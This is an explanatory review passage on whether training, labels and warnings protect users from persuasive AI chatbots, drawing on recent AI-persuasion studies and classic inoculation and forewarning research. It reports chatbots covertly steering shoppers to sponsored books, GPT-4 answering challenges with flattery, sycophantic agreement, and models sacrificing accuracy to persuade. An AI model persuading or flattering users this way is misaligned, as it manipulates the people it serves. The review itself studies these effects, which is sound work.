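# Does Teaching People to Spot Persuasion Tactics Protect Them from AI Advocacy?

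## AI advocacy and how protection from it is measured

AI advocacy is AI output that argues for a position, a product or the system's own earlier answer. An operator may have instructed the system to argue, a sponsor may have paid for it, or the tendency may have come from training without anyone asking for it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now argue well enough that researchers, companies and legislators have proposed ways to protect users. Most of these proposals assume that people who recognize a persuasion attempt will be less moved by it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested that assumption with human persuaders for decades, but most tests with AI date from 2025 and 2026.

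The clearest case of AI advocacy is a political campaign's online chatbot that tries to win people over to a policy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used a chatbot like this in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. Its instructions were to argue from facts and evidence without mentioning its goal.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), regular e-book readers chose a book using either a chatbot instructed to steer them towards sponsored titles or an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top. A fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. Of the readers who used the chatbot, 61.2% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search page.

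A chatbot can also argue for what it has just told the user. When it does this in reply to a user's challenge, the reply is a rhetorical defence. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who questioned the business advice they got from GPT-4, now an old model. As they pushed harder, GPT-4 defended its recommendation more strongly, at first with more statistics and later with apologies and flattery.

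Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. AI advocacy includes both, so reducing its influence does not always leave the user better off. For example, a warning that leads someone to dismiss a sound argument still counts as protection on the measures below.

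The proposed protections are training, labelling and warning:

- **Training** teaches people beforehand how persuasion or AI works. The researchers behind the consultant study want companies to train staff to recognise a chatbot's persuasive tactics. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a game-like tutorial in which people play the part of a language model going through its own training.
- **Labelling** attaches a notice to the content. An identity label tells users only that the speaker or author is an AI, and a sponsorship disclosure tells them that someone has paid. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has obliged providers of chatbots to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI.
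- **Warning** tells people what the AI may do to them. An intent disclosure, for example, is a notice that the AI has been told to persuade, sometimes with the direction and the method.

### The standard experiment

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, usually averaged over a few questions. They then exchange several messages with a chatbot and answer the same questions again. To test a protection such as training, a label or a warning, researchers randomly assign some participants to receive it and others to talk to the same chatbot without it. Better designs add a group whose conversation includes no persuasion.

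The design measures two effects. The persuasive effect is the change in belief, attitude or choice that the AI's advocacy causes. The protective effect is how much smaller the persuasive effect is in people who got a protection than in people who did not.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot argues for banning cars from a town centre, and the average ratings come out like this:

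| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| AI advocacy, no protection | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| AI advocacy, with a warning | 50 | 57 | +7 |

Unprotected people moved 12 points and warned people moved 7, so the protective effect is 5 points, or 42% of the unprotected change. Researchers also report Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers spread around their average. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, d is 5/25, or 0.20. Cohen's d makes results on different scales comparable, provided researchers divide by the same kind of standard deviation. Individual changes usually vary less than ratings, because people's second answers resemble their first. If the changes have a standard deviation of 16 points, the same 5-point effect gives a d of 0.31.

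The neutral group moved too, by 2 points, although nobody argued with them about cars. Answers can drift like this because people think a little more about the question between the two ratings, or guess what the researchers hope to see. If a study admits only opponents of the policy, some of them will have given an unusually low first answer by chance and will answer nearer the middle the second time. A simple before-and-after comparison includes all of this drift in the AI's measured effect.

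Without drift, the chatbot's persuasive effect is 10 points on unprotected people and 5 on warned people. The protective effect is still 5 points, because the drift cancels when one group's change is subtracted from the other's, but as a percentage it rises from 42% to 50%. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no neutral-conversation group, so the 12.6-point effect of their unlabelled chatbot may include some drift, which would also distort any percentage calculated from it. Their comparisons between groups are more reliable because drift cancels there too.

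The subtraction works only if warned people drift as much as everyone else, and they may not. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind might keep their second answer close to their first to look independent, which would be mistaken for protection. Giving some people the warning and then a neutral conversation would show whether this happens.

A percentage reduction means little without the point figures behind it, especially when the chatbot barely persuades anyone. If the protective effect in the car example is uncertain by 2 points either way, the true reduction lies between 3 and 7 points out of 12, or 25% to 58%, which is vague but usable. Now consider a weaker chatbot that moves unprotected people 2 points and warned people 1. That is a 50% reduction, which looks better than the 42% in the car example. But with the same uncertainty of 2 points, the warning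 could do anything from increasing the chatbot's effect by 50% to reducing it by 150%. The 2-point effect on unprotected people is uncertain as well, and if the true figure is 1, the same single point of protection becomes a 100% reduction.

### Recognising, distrusting and being moved

Many studies of protection measure whether people noticed a tactic or how much they trust the AI, rather than whether they changed their minds. Either can change without reducing or increasing the AI's persuasive effect.

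Shoppers can recognize that a book is being advertised and still want it. Salvi and colleagues measured both recognition and choice in the same shoppers. When they warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored", the score for correctly identifying promoted titles rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

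A warning can also lower trust in a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that takes the user's side whether or not the user deserves it. A banner warning of this lowered trust in the chatbot somewhat, but did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

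A person can also be less persuaded without detecting or distrusting anything, for example because they skimmed the chatbot's replies out of boredom. Establishing a protective effect therefore requires measuring people's attitudes or choices, because a higher score on a tactic-spotting quiz or a lower trust rating is not enough.

### How persuasive AI is now

The more persuasive AI is, the more there is to protect against. The best recent estimate of its effect comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Each person chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader and was not told which. In the three experiments on attitudes, the persuader discussed one of ten UK policy proposals. The comparison group chatted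 with an AI about something non-political, so the figures below exclude attitude change that would have happened anyway.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

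The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points on the 100-point scale. The human debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

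In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers measured these effects straight after the conversation, and most of the change in attitudes had disappeared when they asked again months later.

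Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments, with 19,145 participants, covered the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, a chatbot raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, so these figures do not separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from any effect of chatting itself. Still, the finding that AI was more persuasive than advertising fits the other evidence.

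### Persuasion through dense factual claims

How AI persuades people matters for any training that teaches them to spot its tactics. The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. It reports three experiments covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues, in which 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, its knowledge of the user and its post-training, which is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

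Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique that most worries the public, added less than half a point on average. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A model told to focus on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told simply to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3). Storytelling did less well than facts and evidence, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

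The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Of the claims one version of GPT-4o made, 62% were accurate when it was told to load the conversation with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that took part in the work, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. However, false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, its accuracy fell and its persuasiveness did not rise.

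The contest with human experts supports the same account. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and its lead over the coached debaters vanished, which shows that volume and speed cause the advantage. It is an inference that the claims themselves persuade people, but a good one, because the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number, and listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

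Chen and colleagues used the same information-heavy instruction and found no overall gain in persuasion. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. In their transcripts, the use of named sources and numbers had no association with how far people moved, whereas calls to action, such as urging the user to sign a petition, had a strong one. The link with calls to action is only a correlation, and chatbots may make them mainly to users who are already being persuaded. Citing sources also differs from making many claims. The result for the instruction is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. Current AI probably persuades on policy mainly through dense factual argument, but this does not work equally well for every model.

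A chatbot that relies on facts can persuade people with little flattery, false urgency or emotional appeal, so lessons on spotting those tactics are less useful against it. Its statistics are also harder to recognize as a tactic because they look like information, and some of them are informative.

### What paid participants can show

All these figures come from paid participants. In the contest with human experts, listeners earned about £12 an hour and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the levers experiments could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations were not just a chore. Still, few people are likely to spend nine minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot without being paid. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the outside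 world.

Paying participants also distorts the protective effect, in either direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat. Outside a study, a person who learns that a chatbot is trying to change their mind can close the window, which protects them completely, but the experiment could not record this. The researchers also kept the notice on the screen for at least ten seconds before anyone could continue, which few websites will do.

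## Theories of why spotting a tactic should produce resistance

Four theories explain why people who recognise a persuasion attempt might resist it. Psychologists developed inoculation theory, reactance theory and an account of forewarning in the 1960s and 1970s, and marketing researchers added the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. All four concern human persuaders. They describe different mechanisms, so they imply that different protections should work against AI.

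### Persuasion knowledge and the change of meaning

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. Their model describes how people use this knowledge to cope with an "agent", such as a salesperson or an advertiser. Someone buying a used car may know something about cars (topic knowledge), the dealer's reputation and aims (agent knowledge), and sales tricks such as mentioning another interested buyer (persuasion knowledge). According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic.

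The central idea is that people interpret an action differently once they see it as a tactic, a shift called the "change of meaning". For example, a buyer who is told that another customer is coming at four o'clock takes this as useful news, and has no reason to be on guard, until they see it as pressure to buy.

Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested this idea with a form of influence that few people notice. Simply asking people whether they intend to do something they approve of makes them more likely to do it. The researchers asked students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week, sometimes with a sponsor's name under the question. A week later the students reported how often they had flossed:

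| Question about flossing | Times flossed in the week |
|---|---|
| Not asked | 6.41 |
| Asked, no sponsor | 10.00 |
| Asked, sponsor: American Dental Association | 8.30 |
| Asked, sponsor: an invented association of dental manufacturers | 1.75 |

The manufacturers' name made the question look like marketing, and the increase in flossing disappeared. Students who saw the name flossed less than students who got no question, although in a second experiment this gap was small enough to be due to chance (1.92 times against 2.66). In a later experiment, a question about volunteering had less influence on students who had first read a summary of research on such questions. That result favours training, because a short explanation was enough to make an innocent-looking question recognisable as a tactic.

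Spotting a tactic does not always lead to distrust. Isaac and Grayson (2017) showed in *Beyond Skepticism* that when a persuader uses a credible tactic, thinking about persuasion can make people view the persuader and the product more favourably. A money-back guarantee, for example, is a sales tactic, but it also gives the seller a reason to offer a product that works.

### Inoculation

William McGuire's theory starts from beliefs that nobody questions, which he called cultural truisms. One example is that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He compared people who hold such beliefs to people raised in a germ-free environment. They feel sure of their beliefs but have never had to defend them, so a strong attack can easily shake them. Exposure to a weakened attack should build up their defences, as a vaccine does.

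An inoculation has two parts, a threat and a refutation. The threat makes people realise that someone could attack their belief, which motivates them to defend it. The refutation presents one or more counterarguments and answers them. To protect the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, McGuire raised the objection that this would swamp medical facilities and then rebutted it. People can either read the rebuttal (passive inoculation) or write their own (active inoculation).

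How far the protection extends depends on whether it comes from the refutation or the threat. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, attacked students' health beliefs either with the arguments he had just refuted or with new ones. The refutation protected them almost completely against the same arguments but not at all against new ones. Two earlier experiments had found good protection against new arguments too, but those left two days or a week between the inoculation and the attack. To explain the difference, McGuire proposed that a refutation discredits particular arguments at once, whereas the threat prompts people to build a wider case for their belief, which takes time. When he supplied supporting arguments along with the refutation, students resisted new arguments straight away, which fits this explanation.

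Supporting arguments alone strengthened beliefs the most before the attack but gave little protection against it. Feeling surer of an opinion after a lesson is therefore a poor sign that someone can defend it.

More recent programmes inoculate people against a technique instead of an argument. They might show mild examples of scapegoating or false dilemmas so that people recognise these on any topic. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), which reports a successful replication of McGuire's first experiment, points out that this process differs from McGuire's, which strengthens a particular belief. Technique training teaches people to recognise manipulation, but they may recognise misleading content and still absorb it. However, it can cover topics that the trainer did not foresee, which McGuire's method cannot easily do.

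McGuire doubted that all his findings would apply to controversial beliefs. People who hold such beliefs already know that others disagree, so it takes less of a threat to make them use supporting arguments. Most experiments on political chatbots concern disputed policies, where his theory gives less reason to expect that a threat will help.

### Forewarning and reactance

A forewarning alerts people to a coming persuasion attempt but gives them no arguments against it. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in 1977 that forewarning works through counterarguing, meaning that people think of objections before they hear the message. To do this, they need to know the topic and the side the speaker will take, and they need a little time.

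People can also counterargue as they receive a message. Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forewarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, told some students that a message was meant to persuade them. These students produced more counterarguments and fewer favourable thoughts than unwarned students, and the message persuaded them less. The differences were larger when the issue affected the students directly.

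Petty and Cacioppo had predicted this from reactance theory, which Jack Brehm published in 1966. Brehm held that people who think they are free to choose will resist when someone threatens that freedom. They may dispute the message, turn against its source or do the opposite of what they are told. They react more strongly when the freedom is more important to them or the pressure is greater. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* applies the theory to advertising, proposing that people who realise a sponsor wants to persuade them feel less free to think what they like, and regain that freedom by discounting the sponsor's claims.

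Counterarguing and reactance can occur together, but they can lead people to respond differently to good arguments. Someone looking for objections to a sound argument may find none and accept it. Reactance is a response to pressure, so it can lead people to reject true claims as readily as false ones. It should also be weaker against a courteous chatbot that lays out evidence and invites questions, because users will feel little pressure.

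Warning people about a persuasive message can even make them agree with it more. Wood and Quinn (*Forewarned and forearmed*, 2003) explain that a warning's effect depends on the motive it arouses. People who want to protect their existing opinion will resist. People who want to seem open-minded may move towards the middle, and those who fear looking gullible may shift before they hear the message, so that nobody can say it persuaded them.

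### From noticing to resisting

The claim that spotting a tactic protects people depends on four steps. They must notice the attempt, judge it improper, be willing and able to answer it, and apply that answer to their own belief. Suppose that 80% of the people who reach each step complete it. Then 41% will complete all four. Training that made everyone notice the attempt would raise this to only 51%, because people would still fail at the other three steps.

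**Noticing a persuasion attempt** takes more than reading a label. Williams and colleagues had some students count their own blinks while answering a question, supposedly from an organic growers' association, about eating fatty food. Such a question normally makes people less likely to choose fatty food. Of the undistracted students, 78% later chose cookies over rice cakes, about the same as students not asked about fatty food. Only 40% of the distracted students did, so the question had influenced them as it would have if no sponsor had been named. Yet in a small separate test, distracted students could pick out the sponsor's name almost as often as the others. They had apparently read the name without connecting it to persuasion. A user busy with a task may do the same with a notice above a chat window.

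**Judging the attempt improper** is separate from noticing it. Advertising researchers distinguish conceptual persuasion knowledge (knowing that something is an advertisement) from attitudinal persuasion knowledge (being sceptical of it). People can have the first without the second, particularly when the tactic seems fair. Resistance may not require disapproval. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, the tutorial made people less likely to do what the AI wanted across three scenarios, but it also made the AI's hotel recommendation seem more truthful.

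**Answering the attempt** requires motivation and knowledge. Reactance theory and Petty and Cacioppo's evidence both suggest that people try harder when the issue matters to them, so a warning should protect voters facing a tax rise better than shoppers choosing an e-book. But motivation is little use without counterarguments. McGuire's students had just learned to defend their beliefs, but new arguments still persuaded them.

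**Applying the answer to one's own belief** can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. A person may conclude that a chatbot's statistics are one-sided and still base an opinion on them because they are the only statistics the person has. People can also apply the lesson too widely. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes how a bad experience with one tactic can grow into a belief that all advertising is untruthful.

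### Predictions for AI

A warning should protect people most when it tells them something they did not know. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports that people focused on avoiding losses were warier of advertising than people focused on gains, except when the manipulative intent was obvious or well hidden. Prompting suspicion made the gain-focused people react like the loss-focused people. Most people who open a chatbot already know that it is an AI, so an identity label should do little. An intent disclosure, such as a notice that the chatbot has been told to argue for a car ban, should do more. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests part of this prediction by comparing a general warning with one that also gives the direction of the argument. If the prediction is right, general warnings should lose their value as the public learns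 what AI can do.

Spotting tactics should help less when the AI persuades with relevant facts, as it mostly seems to do on policy. A trainer cannot rebut all of these facts beforehand, and users who recognise the use of evidence as a tactic may still consider it legitimate. Recognition may also lead them to examine the arguments more closely, a possibility that *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* draws from the persuasion knowledge model. Closer examination exposes weak arguments but can make strong ones more convincing.

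People may not recognize flattery and suggested wording as persuasion. Their persuasion knowledge comes mostly from advertisements and salespeople, and *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* argues that they can use different parts of it in a conversation than on a web page. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) audited the persuasive techniques that five language models use when people only want information or advice. Human replies on Reddit relied more on negative emotion and the personal testimony of non-experts than the models did. Poungpeth thinks this difference may help explain why people see the models as impartial.

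Noticing these influences would not solve the problem either, because a writing assistant that suggests a phrase offers no argument to refute. These theories fit flattery even less well, since they mainly explain how people hold on to an opinion under attack, and a sycophantic chatbot supports the opinion the user already has. To resist it, users would have to doubt themselves, and strengthening their existing beliefs could make that harder.

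Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, recognises part of this difficulty, noting that an AI's distortions need not be intended to manipulate and that lessons about AI aim to build a new skill rather than protect an old attitude. He nevertheless proposes a form of inoculation in which students experience AI failures under guidance, and acknowledges that it is untested. He argues against simply telling students that AI makes things up, because he considers this one of McGuire's weak "supportive" defences. That comparison is doubtful, since McGuire's supportive defence gave people reasons for a belief they already held, whereas telling students that AI makes things up is closer to a threat.

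### When resistance is a mistake

In Friestad and Wright's model, coping with persuasion means staying in control of one's own decision, which may include accepting a good argument. Whether someone should discount an argument because an advocate made it depends on how much they have to rely on the advocate.

An invented example shows when discounting is reasonable. Suppose 20 true, equally important facts bear on a car ban, and 14 of them support the ban if it is a good idea, but only 8 if it is a bad one. A neutral adviser picks six facts at random, and all six support the ban. This is about 107 times as likely if the ban is good as if it is bad, so a listener who began undecided should now be about 99% confident that it is good. An advocate, however, could find six supporting facts in either case, so hearing the same six from an advocate should leave the listener undecided. An intent disclosure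 can therefore justify giving true statements less weight, without any reactance or suspicion of lying.

The same reasoning does not apply to an argument that listeners can check. A correct calculation is correct whoever presents it, and one decisive fact can settle a question even if an advocate chose it. Rejecting such an argument because of its source is the genetic fallacy. The students who flossed less after seeing the manufacturers' name may have made a similar mistake, since a company's wish to sell floss is not evidence that flossing is useless.

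Researchers can test for this error by having the AI make both sound and misleading arguments, with and without a warning. If the warning improves discernment, the ability to tell sound content from misleading content, it should reduce the effect of the misleading arguments more than that of the sound ones. If it reduces both equally, it has only made people harder to persuade.

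## Experiments on inoculation and forewarning against human persuasion

Inoculation and forewarning each make people harder to persuade, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations on average. Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments in which people read or heard one prepared message and could not argue with it.

### A classic inoculation experiment

McGuire's experiments in the 1960s set the pattern that psychologists still follow. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, lay out its usual steps before applying them to a chatbot. If the belief under attack is that everyone should see a doctor once a year, a student goes through them like this:

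1. The student rates how certain they are of the belief on a 15-point scale. Because it is a truism, most people start near the top.
2. The student reads a short essay that raises an objection and answers it. Other students write their own answer, read an essay that only supports the belief, or get no preparation.
3. The student rates the belief again, which shows whether the preparation has changed it.
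4. Immediately or some days later, the student reads a persuasive essay against annual check-ups.
5. The student rates the belief a final time.

Researchers compare how much belief falls between the last two ratings in prepared and unprepared students. The middle rating matters because the preparation itself can weaken a belief. If researchers count only the change after the attack, a student who drops from 13 to 11 while reading the objections and then stays at 11 looks fully resistant.

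### Pooled results for inoculation

In 2010 Banas and Rains published a meta-analysis that pooled 54 tests from fifty years of inoculation research. The figure later writers usually cite, d = 0.43, compares inoculated people with people who got no preparation. The advantage over people who had read only supporting arguments was about half as large, at 0.22. This second comparison is the better test of the theory because both groups spent the same few minutes on the topic. The smaller advantage also suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from learning more about the subject.

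A chatbot can produce arguments that no trainer anticipated, so it matters whether inoculation works against new ones. McGuire's 1961 experiment found that a refutation alone gave no immediate protection against them. Banas and Rains, however, found that inoculation worked about equally well whether the attack used the refuted arguments or different ones. Protection may even spread to other subjects. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) found that inoculated people also resisted attacks on two of three topics that the inoculation had not mentioned. They produced more counterarguments on those topics, which seems to explain most of the spread. This is encouraging for training, but the result on the third topic shows that the spread is not reliable.

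Other pooled results fit the theory less well. McGuire held that a sense of threat motivates people to build defences, but Banas and Rains found no reliable increase in resistance where people felt more threatened or where they cared more about the issue. The evidence that inoculation works therefore seems stronger than psychologists' explanation of why it works, and a trainer cannot assume that a more alarming lesson about AI will protect people better.

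### Pooled results for forewarning

Wood and Quinn pooled experiments on forewarning that had appeared by 1999. In all of them, experimenters warned people of a message against their existing view, no more than 15 minutes ahead. The results depend on when the experimenters measured opinion and on whom they compared:

| Comparison | Experiments | Average difference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Warned against unwarned people, before the message | 20 | 0.37 towards the message |
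| Warned against unwarned people, after both got the message | 17 | 0.38 away from the message |
| People who got warning and message against people who got neither | 7 | 0.21 towards the message |

The middle row shows the protective effect. Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 experiments found an effect of almost the same size. Wood and Quinn's estimate fell only to 0.34 when they dropped the three most extreme results, and published and unpublished studies did not differ reliably.

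The last row shows that people are still persuaded after a warning. Wood and Quinn's data on a 1986 experiment by Fukada allow a rough estimate of how much a warning reduces a message's effect. People who were warned and then read the message ended up 0.85 standard deviations closer to its position than people who got neither. Unwarned readers were another 0.54 closer, so the warning removed about 39% of the message's effect.

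People who have heard only that someone will argue against their view shift towards that person's position before hearing the message. They shifted strongly when they expected an expert (d = 0.71) and not at all when they expected someone like themselves. When experimenters then said that the message was cancelled, warned and unwarned people no longer differed reliably. This fits Wood and Quinn's explanation that people shift early to avoid looking gullible. A test of AI warnings that tells people the AI intends to persuade them, then asks for their opinion before the chat starts, could therefore record the warning itself as persuasive, even if it would have protected them during the conversation.

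### When a warning works

The average of 0.38 combines very different effects for topics that affect people and topics that do not. Six experiments varied this directly. In several of them, researchers told students about a new university policy, such as a compulsory exam before graduation, and said that it would start either soon or years later. The warning's protective effect was 0.92 when the topic mattered to people and 0.01 when it did not. Petty and Cacioppo's experiment was one of the six, so the pattern they reported holds beyond their own laboratory. For inoculation, by contrast, how much the topic mattered to people made no reliable difference, perhaps because an inoculation supplies the counterarguments that a warned person has to think up alone.

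Warnings also work only when people pay attention. In three experiments, people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the protection disappeared. In three others, people wrote down their thoughts on the topic in between, and the protection looked larger than average (0.64), though the difference could be due to chance. Extra time between the warning and the message added protection only in experiments on topics that mattered to the audience, presumably because those people used the time to think of objections.

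Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade worked as well as warnings that gave the topic and the speaker's side. Wood and Quinn take this as evidence against reactance, since a stated intent to persuade should feel like more of a threat to people's freedom. The result also doesn't support the idea that a chatbot's disclosure of persuasive intent must include which side it will argue. But these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in other ways, and each group had only three to seven experiments, so they could easily have missed a real advantage for specific warnings.

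Wood and Quinn conclude that a good warning would also urge people to think carefully about the issue. Their results suggest that a warning above a chat window will best protect users who care about the subject and stop to think before typing.

### Showing people that they have been fooled

People can understand a persuasion tactic and still assume that it works only on others. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) tested a way to counter this assumption. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that use legitimate authorities, who have real expertise relevant to the product, from those that use illegitimate ones, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker.

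After this lesson, students found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive. The lesson thus improved their discernment, which a general warning against advertising would not have done. In a second experiment, the lesson also applied to advertisements the students had not seen before.

In the third experiment, the researchers compared two ways of telling students that they were vulnerable. Some students only read that people like them fall for fake authorities. Others first looked at an advertisement with a fake expert and wrote down how convincing they found it. The researchers then had them look back at their answers and told them that, if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. This demonstration produced the most resistance.

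The demonstration probably worked better than the lesson alone because the students could not dismiss it. Anyone can believe that fake experts fool only other people, but this is harder to believe when an answer they wrote two minutes earlier shows otherwise. The lesson teaches students how to check an advertisement, but accepting that the tactic works on them gives them a reason to do it.

In a similar exercise with AI, trainees could rate a policy, discuss it with a chatbot, rate it again, and then learn that the chatbot had instructions to argue one side. Deciding what to teach them next would be harder. The students could ask of any advertisement whether the person in it was an expert on the product. There is no such simple cue when a chatbot persuades with dozens of factual claims, and users who have just learned that they are easy to persuade may have no better response than to distrust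 all of them.

### Games and videos about techniques

Much recent work on inoculation teaches people about the techniques of misinformation. *Bad News*, an online game, puts players in charge of a fake news outlet and has them gain followers through methods such as impersonation and emotional language. This is a form of active inoculation, because players practise a weakened version of the attack instead of reading about it. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025) describes Maertens's replication of an earlier study of the game by Roozenbeek and van der Linden. After playing, people rated fake headlines as significantly less reliable, and the effect was larger than in the original study.

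Short videos also teach people to spot persuasion tactics, with less effort from the viewer. Roozenbeek and colleagues tested a set of them in 2022, each about 90 seconds long. A typical video explains one technique, such as scapegoating or the false dilemma, using harmless examples from films and cartoons. After watching, viewers became better at distinguishing invented social media posts that used the technique from neutral ones.

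These experiments measure whether people recognise or distrust manipulative content, whereas McGuire's measured whether people kept their own beliefs after those beliefs were attacked. Recognising manipulation can be useful, for example if it stops people from sharing a misleading post, but it does not show that they are protected against persuasion. There is a separate dispute over whether lower ratings for fake headlines come from greater suspicion of all headlines.

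*An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation* (2026), a systematic review of these games and videos, says they apply several recent extensions of inoculation theory in novel ways, so the average of 0.43 from the older research may not apply to them. Their scores may look similar when researchers convert them to Cohen's d, but a d of 0.4 on a headline rating measures a different outcome from a d of 0.4 on a belief.

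### MindFort: a chatbot as the trainer

Szabó and colleagues measured the same kind of outcome as McGuire but had an AI deliver the training. Their system, MindFort, includes a chatbot called Forty, built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Forty first sides with the misinformation, then leads the user point by point towards refuting it. The researchers hoped that a conversation, unlike a printed refutation, would adapt to each person's views.

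They recruited 65 people online and analysed the answers of 61. Everyone took four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. For each person, one lesson used the chatbot, one used a supportive essay, one asked them to research and write their own refutations, and one gave no preparation. Each lesson then presented a convincing five-paragraph essay that argued against the true belief and misused citations. Participants rated their certainty on the 15-point scale from McGuire's experiments.

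The results depend heavily on the method of analysis:

| Preparation | Average fall in certainty after the attack | Protective effect from these averages | Protective effect in the fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | – | – |
| Supportive essay | 1.80 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Writing refutations | 1.62 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.68 | 0.32 |

In the simple averages, the chatbot protected people much more than the other conditions did, and the difference between the chatbot and no preparation was statistically significant (p = 0.001). But a test of all four conditions together was not significant (p = 0.09). In the fuller model, which allows for differences between people and between topics, the chatbot's estimated protective effect was only 0.32 points, with a standard error of 0.38, which is easily consistent with no effect. The topic clearly mattered, since the essay against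 exercise swayed people far more than the one against dental hygiene.

The researchers removed outliers before comparing the averages, which may explain part of the gap. In the chatbot lessons, certainty rose by 0.24 points during the training and fell by 0.50 after the attack, which should leave people about a quarter of a point below where they started. The reported fall from start to finish is 1.35 points. These three figures cannot all describe the same people, so the outlier rule probably removed different participants from different comparisons, including some whom the essay had moved a long way. People who had read the supportive essay lost the least certainty from start to finish (0.54 points), although no pair of conditions differed reliably on that measure.

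*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* seems to show that a chatbot can deliver an inoculation and that people find it about as engaging as the alternatives. Its protective effect still seems uncertain, although the paper presents the method as validated. The experiment also had no delay between training and attack, but the researchers note that inoculation usually works better after one.

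MindFort used AI to train people, but the persuasive attack was still a fixed essay, so the study does not show whether people trained by one chatbot can resist another. Szabó and colleagues describe a game by Tang and Sergeeva that comes closer to a live exchange. Players try to win over a simulated public made of language models. The game improved players' ability to recognise and counter misinformation, but again the AI was not the persuader.

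### From a fixed message to a conversation

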